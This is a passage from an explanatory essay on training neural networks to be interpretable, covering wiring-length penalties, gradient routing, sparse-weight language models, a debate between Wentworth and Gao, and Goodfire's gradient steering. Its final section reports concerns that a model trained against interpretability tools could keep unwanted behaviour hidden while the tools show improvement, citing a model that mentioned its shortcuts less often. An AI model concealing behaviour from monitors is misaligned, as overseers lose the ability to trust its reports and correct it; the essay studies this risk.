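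The division results have a similar limit. The networks found a general rule sooner, but we can't tell from their accuracy on new problems whether they are better organised inside than networks that found a rule through weight decay.

### Shorter wires and directed gradients

Liu, Gan and Tegmark took another approach in 2023, inspired by the brain. They gave each neuron a position in space and penalised connections for their length as well as their size. In a simple version, the penalty is

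$$\sum_{i,j}|w_{ij}|\,d_{ij},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them.

Penalising each connection by the size of its weight times its length can separate jobs that weight decay leaves mixed. For example, if the neurons for $p$ and $q$ are one unit apart and the layers are also one unit apart, a network that keeps $p$ and $q$ in separate neurons has four straight connections of weight 1 and a penalty of 4. A network whose neurons represent $(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $(p-q)/\sqrt2$ also needs diagonal connections and has a penalty of about 6.8. Weight decay would penalise both networks equally.

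But penalising long connections can discourage reuse. If a network has to add one pair of numbers on its left side and another on its right, a shared adder needs long connections to both, so two local copies may incur a smaller penalty. A length penalty therefore favours separate parts more reliably than shared ones.

Gradient routing (Cloud et al., 2024) controls where a network learns by letting people choose which training examples can change which weights. If examples about poultry can change only one group of neurons, knowledge about poultry should collect there, where people can inspect or remove it. In the counting network, routing each category to its own neuron would produce the patchwork by design. To get a single adder instead, someone would have to know in advance that all ten categories need the same computation.

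### Lifting the constraint

To find out whether training keeps a structure unaided, researchers have to remove the constraint and continue training. Nordenfors and colleagues did this for rotational symmetry, and whether the symmetry lasted depended partly on the batch size.

Gao and colleagues and Sheppard and colleagues kept their constraints on until training ended, so their main results concern how training reaches structured solutions, not whether it keeps them. In the sparse models, each training step updates all the weights, including those at zero, and the constraint then resets most of them to zero. Gradient descent therefore repeatedly leaves the set of sparse solutions, which hints that it might not stay there without the constraint.

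If the resetting stopped, the network would probably lose much of its sparsity, since models with more non-zero weights reach a lower loss. Even with the constraint in place, Gao and colleagues found that training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made their circuits larger, which may reflect the same tendency.

The division networks might keep their structure more easily than the butterfly networks. Once the division networks answer every problem correctly, the main loss does little to change them, and with enough training examples weight decay also favours a general rule over memorised answers. The butterfly networks could still draw the body more accurately, so removing the autoencoder would leave a gradient that might disturb their regular patterns.

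### Can we guess the right structure?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that such constraints will work. He argues that the world has its own natural division into parts, which people have to discover by studying the world or networks trained on it. He compares choosing a structure in advance to drawing a map of New York without looking at the city. Even if a general idea such as sparsity is right, he argues, the details of a particular penalty probably aren't. And when a guess fails, the resulting mess doesn't show how to improve it.

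He gives the example of random forests, which combine many decision trees. A single tree is easy to follow, but people could not simply read off how a forest worked, though they could find some meaningful structure in it. Much the same is true of neural networks today.

Leo Gao replied that this would be convincing if a guess had to be almost entirely right to help at all. Sparse autoencoders rely on one crude guess, that only a few concepts are active at a time, yet Gao thinks their features are closer to real concepts than single neurons are. Training with sparse weights adds a second crude guess, that each concept interacts with only a few others. Circuits that used to need many tangled features then became simple. Gao concludes that it's worth adding such constraints one at a time and checking whether each makes the model easier to understand.

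The results so far support Gao's claim that imperfect constraints can help. Drori mostly reproduced the smaller circuits, and single weights are easier to describe in sparse models. But Drori's nonsense circuit supports part of Wentworth's worry, because it shows that an explanation can be simple and readable without identifying the model's real parts. Gao's first example is also open to question, because Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits in ordinary language models are as sparse when described with neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders.

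A constraint's effect on performance provides some feedback that Wentworth's argument leaves out. If a constraint matches the structure of a task, it should narrow the search and help the network learn. Compressing activity helped with modular division, whereas sparse weights made language models worse. Part of the disadvantage of sparse weights comes from hardware rather than a poor match with the task, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

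Gao thinks the estimated 100- to 1,000-fold loss of efficiency is pessimistic, because the team focused on making the method work and did little to make it efficient. He doesn't expect sparse training to catch up with ordinary training. But he argues that a fully understandable model would be very valuable for research even if it were a hundred times less efficient than the best models. He equates that gap to being one generation of GPT behind. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, he calls the need to train new models a downside, which he accepts because the approach makes the circuits so clean.

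Gao and colleagues may have found a way round this. They also trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, using small networks called "bridges" to translate between the two models' internal activity. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the one for a single mark, and translated the change into the dense model. This made the dense model much more likely to close the text with a single mark. The result is preliminary, but it suggests that a sparse model can help explain an ordinary one without replacing it.

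### Working with the gradient

*Intentionally designing the future of AI*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, argues for steering training without fighting gradient descent. In its example, a model learns from mathematical solutions written in the style of a pirate. Each update improves the model's mathematics and makes it talk more like a pirate. Interpretability tools can divide the update into labelled parts, so that a person or another AI model can choose which parts to keep.

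According to Goodfire, simply deleting the pirate part of each gradient doesn't work, because the training data still rewards pirate speech and the model learns another way to represent it. The company says it has other algorithms that avoid this problem, but the essay doesn't explain how they work. The essay's most concrete evidence comes from training a model to make fewer false statements. The reward came from a detector applied to a frozen copy of the model. Goodfire reports that the detector could still recognise false statements in the trained model.

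Critics think this only postpones the problem. Unless people can identify and correctly interpret every part of an update, the model may learn the unwanted behaviour through the parts they don't understand. It could then behave just as badly while the tools show an improvement, as happened when Google's accidental penalty made a model mention its shortcuts less often. The frozen detector is some evidence against this, but only for one behaviour.

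Goodfire accepts that using interpretability tools in training could make them less reliable as a safety check. It suggests training with tools that take little compute and testing with different, more thorough ones, but calls this hypothetical. Both sets of tools may also rely on the same assumptions about how networks represent concepts, and could then miss the same problems.

Choosing what a model learns also leaves open how the model implements it. A model that learns the mathematics but not the pirate speech could still add with one circuit or ten. Goodfire hopes to specify whole computations eventually, but says its current methods mostly shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits.
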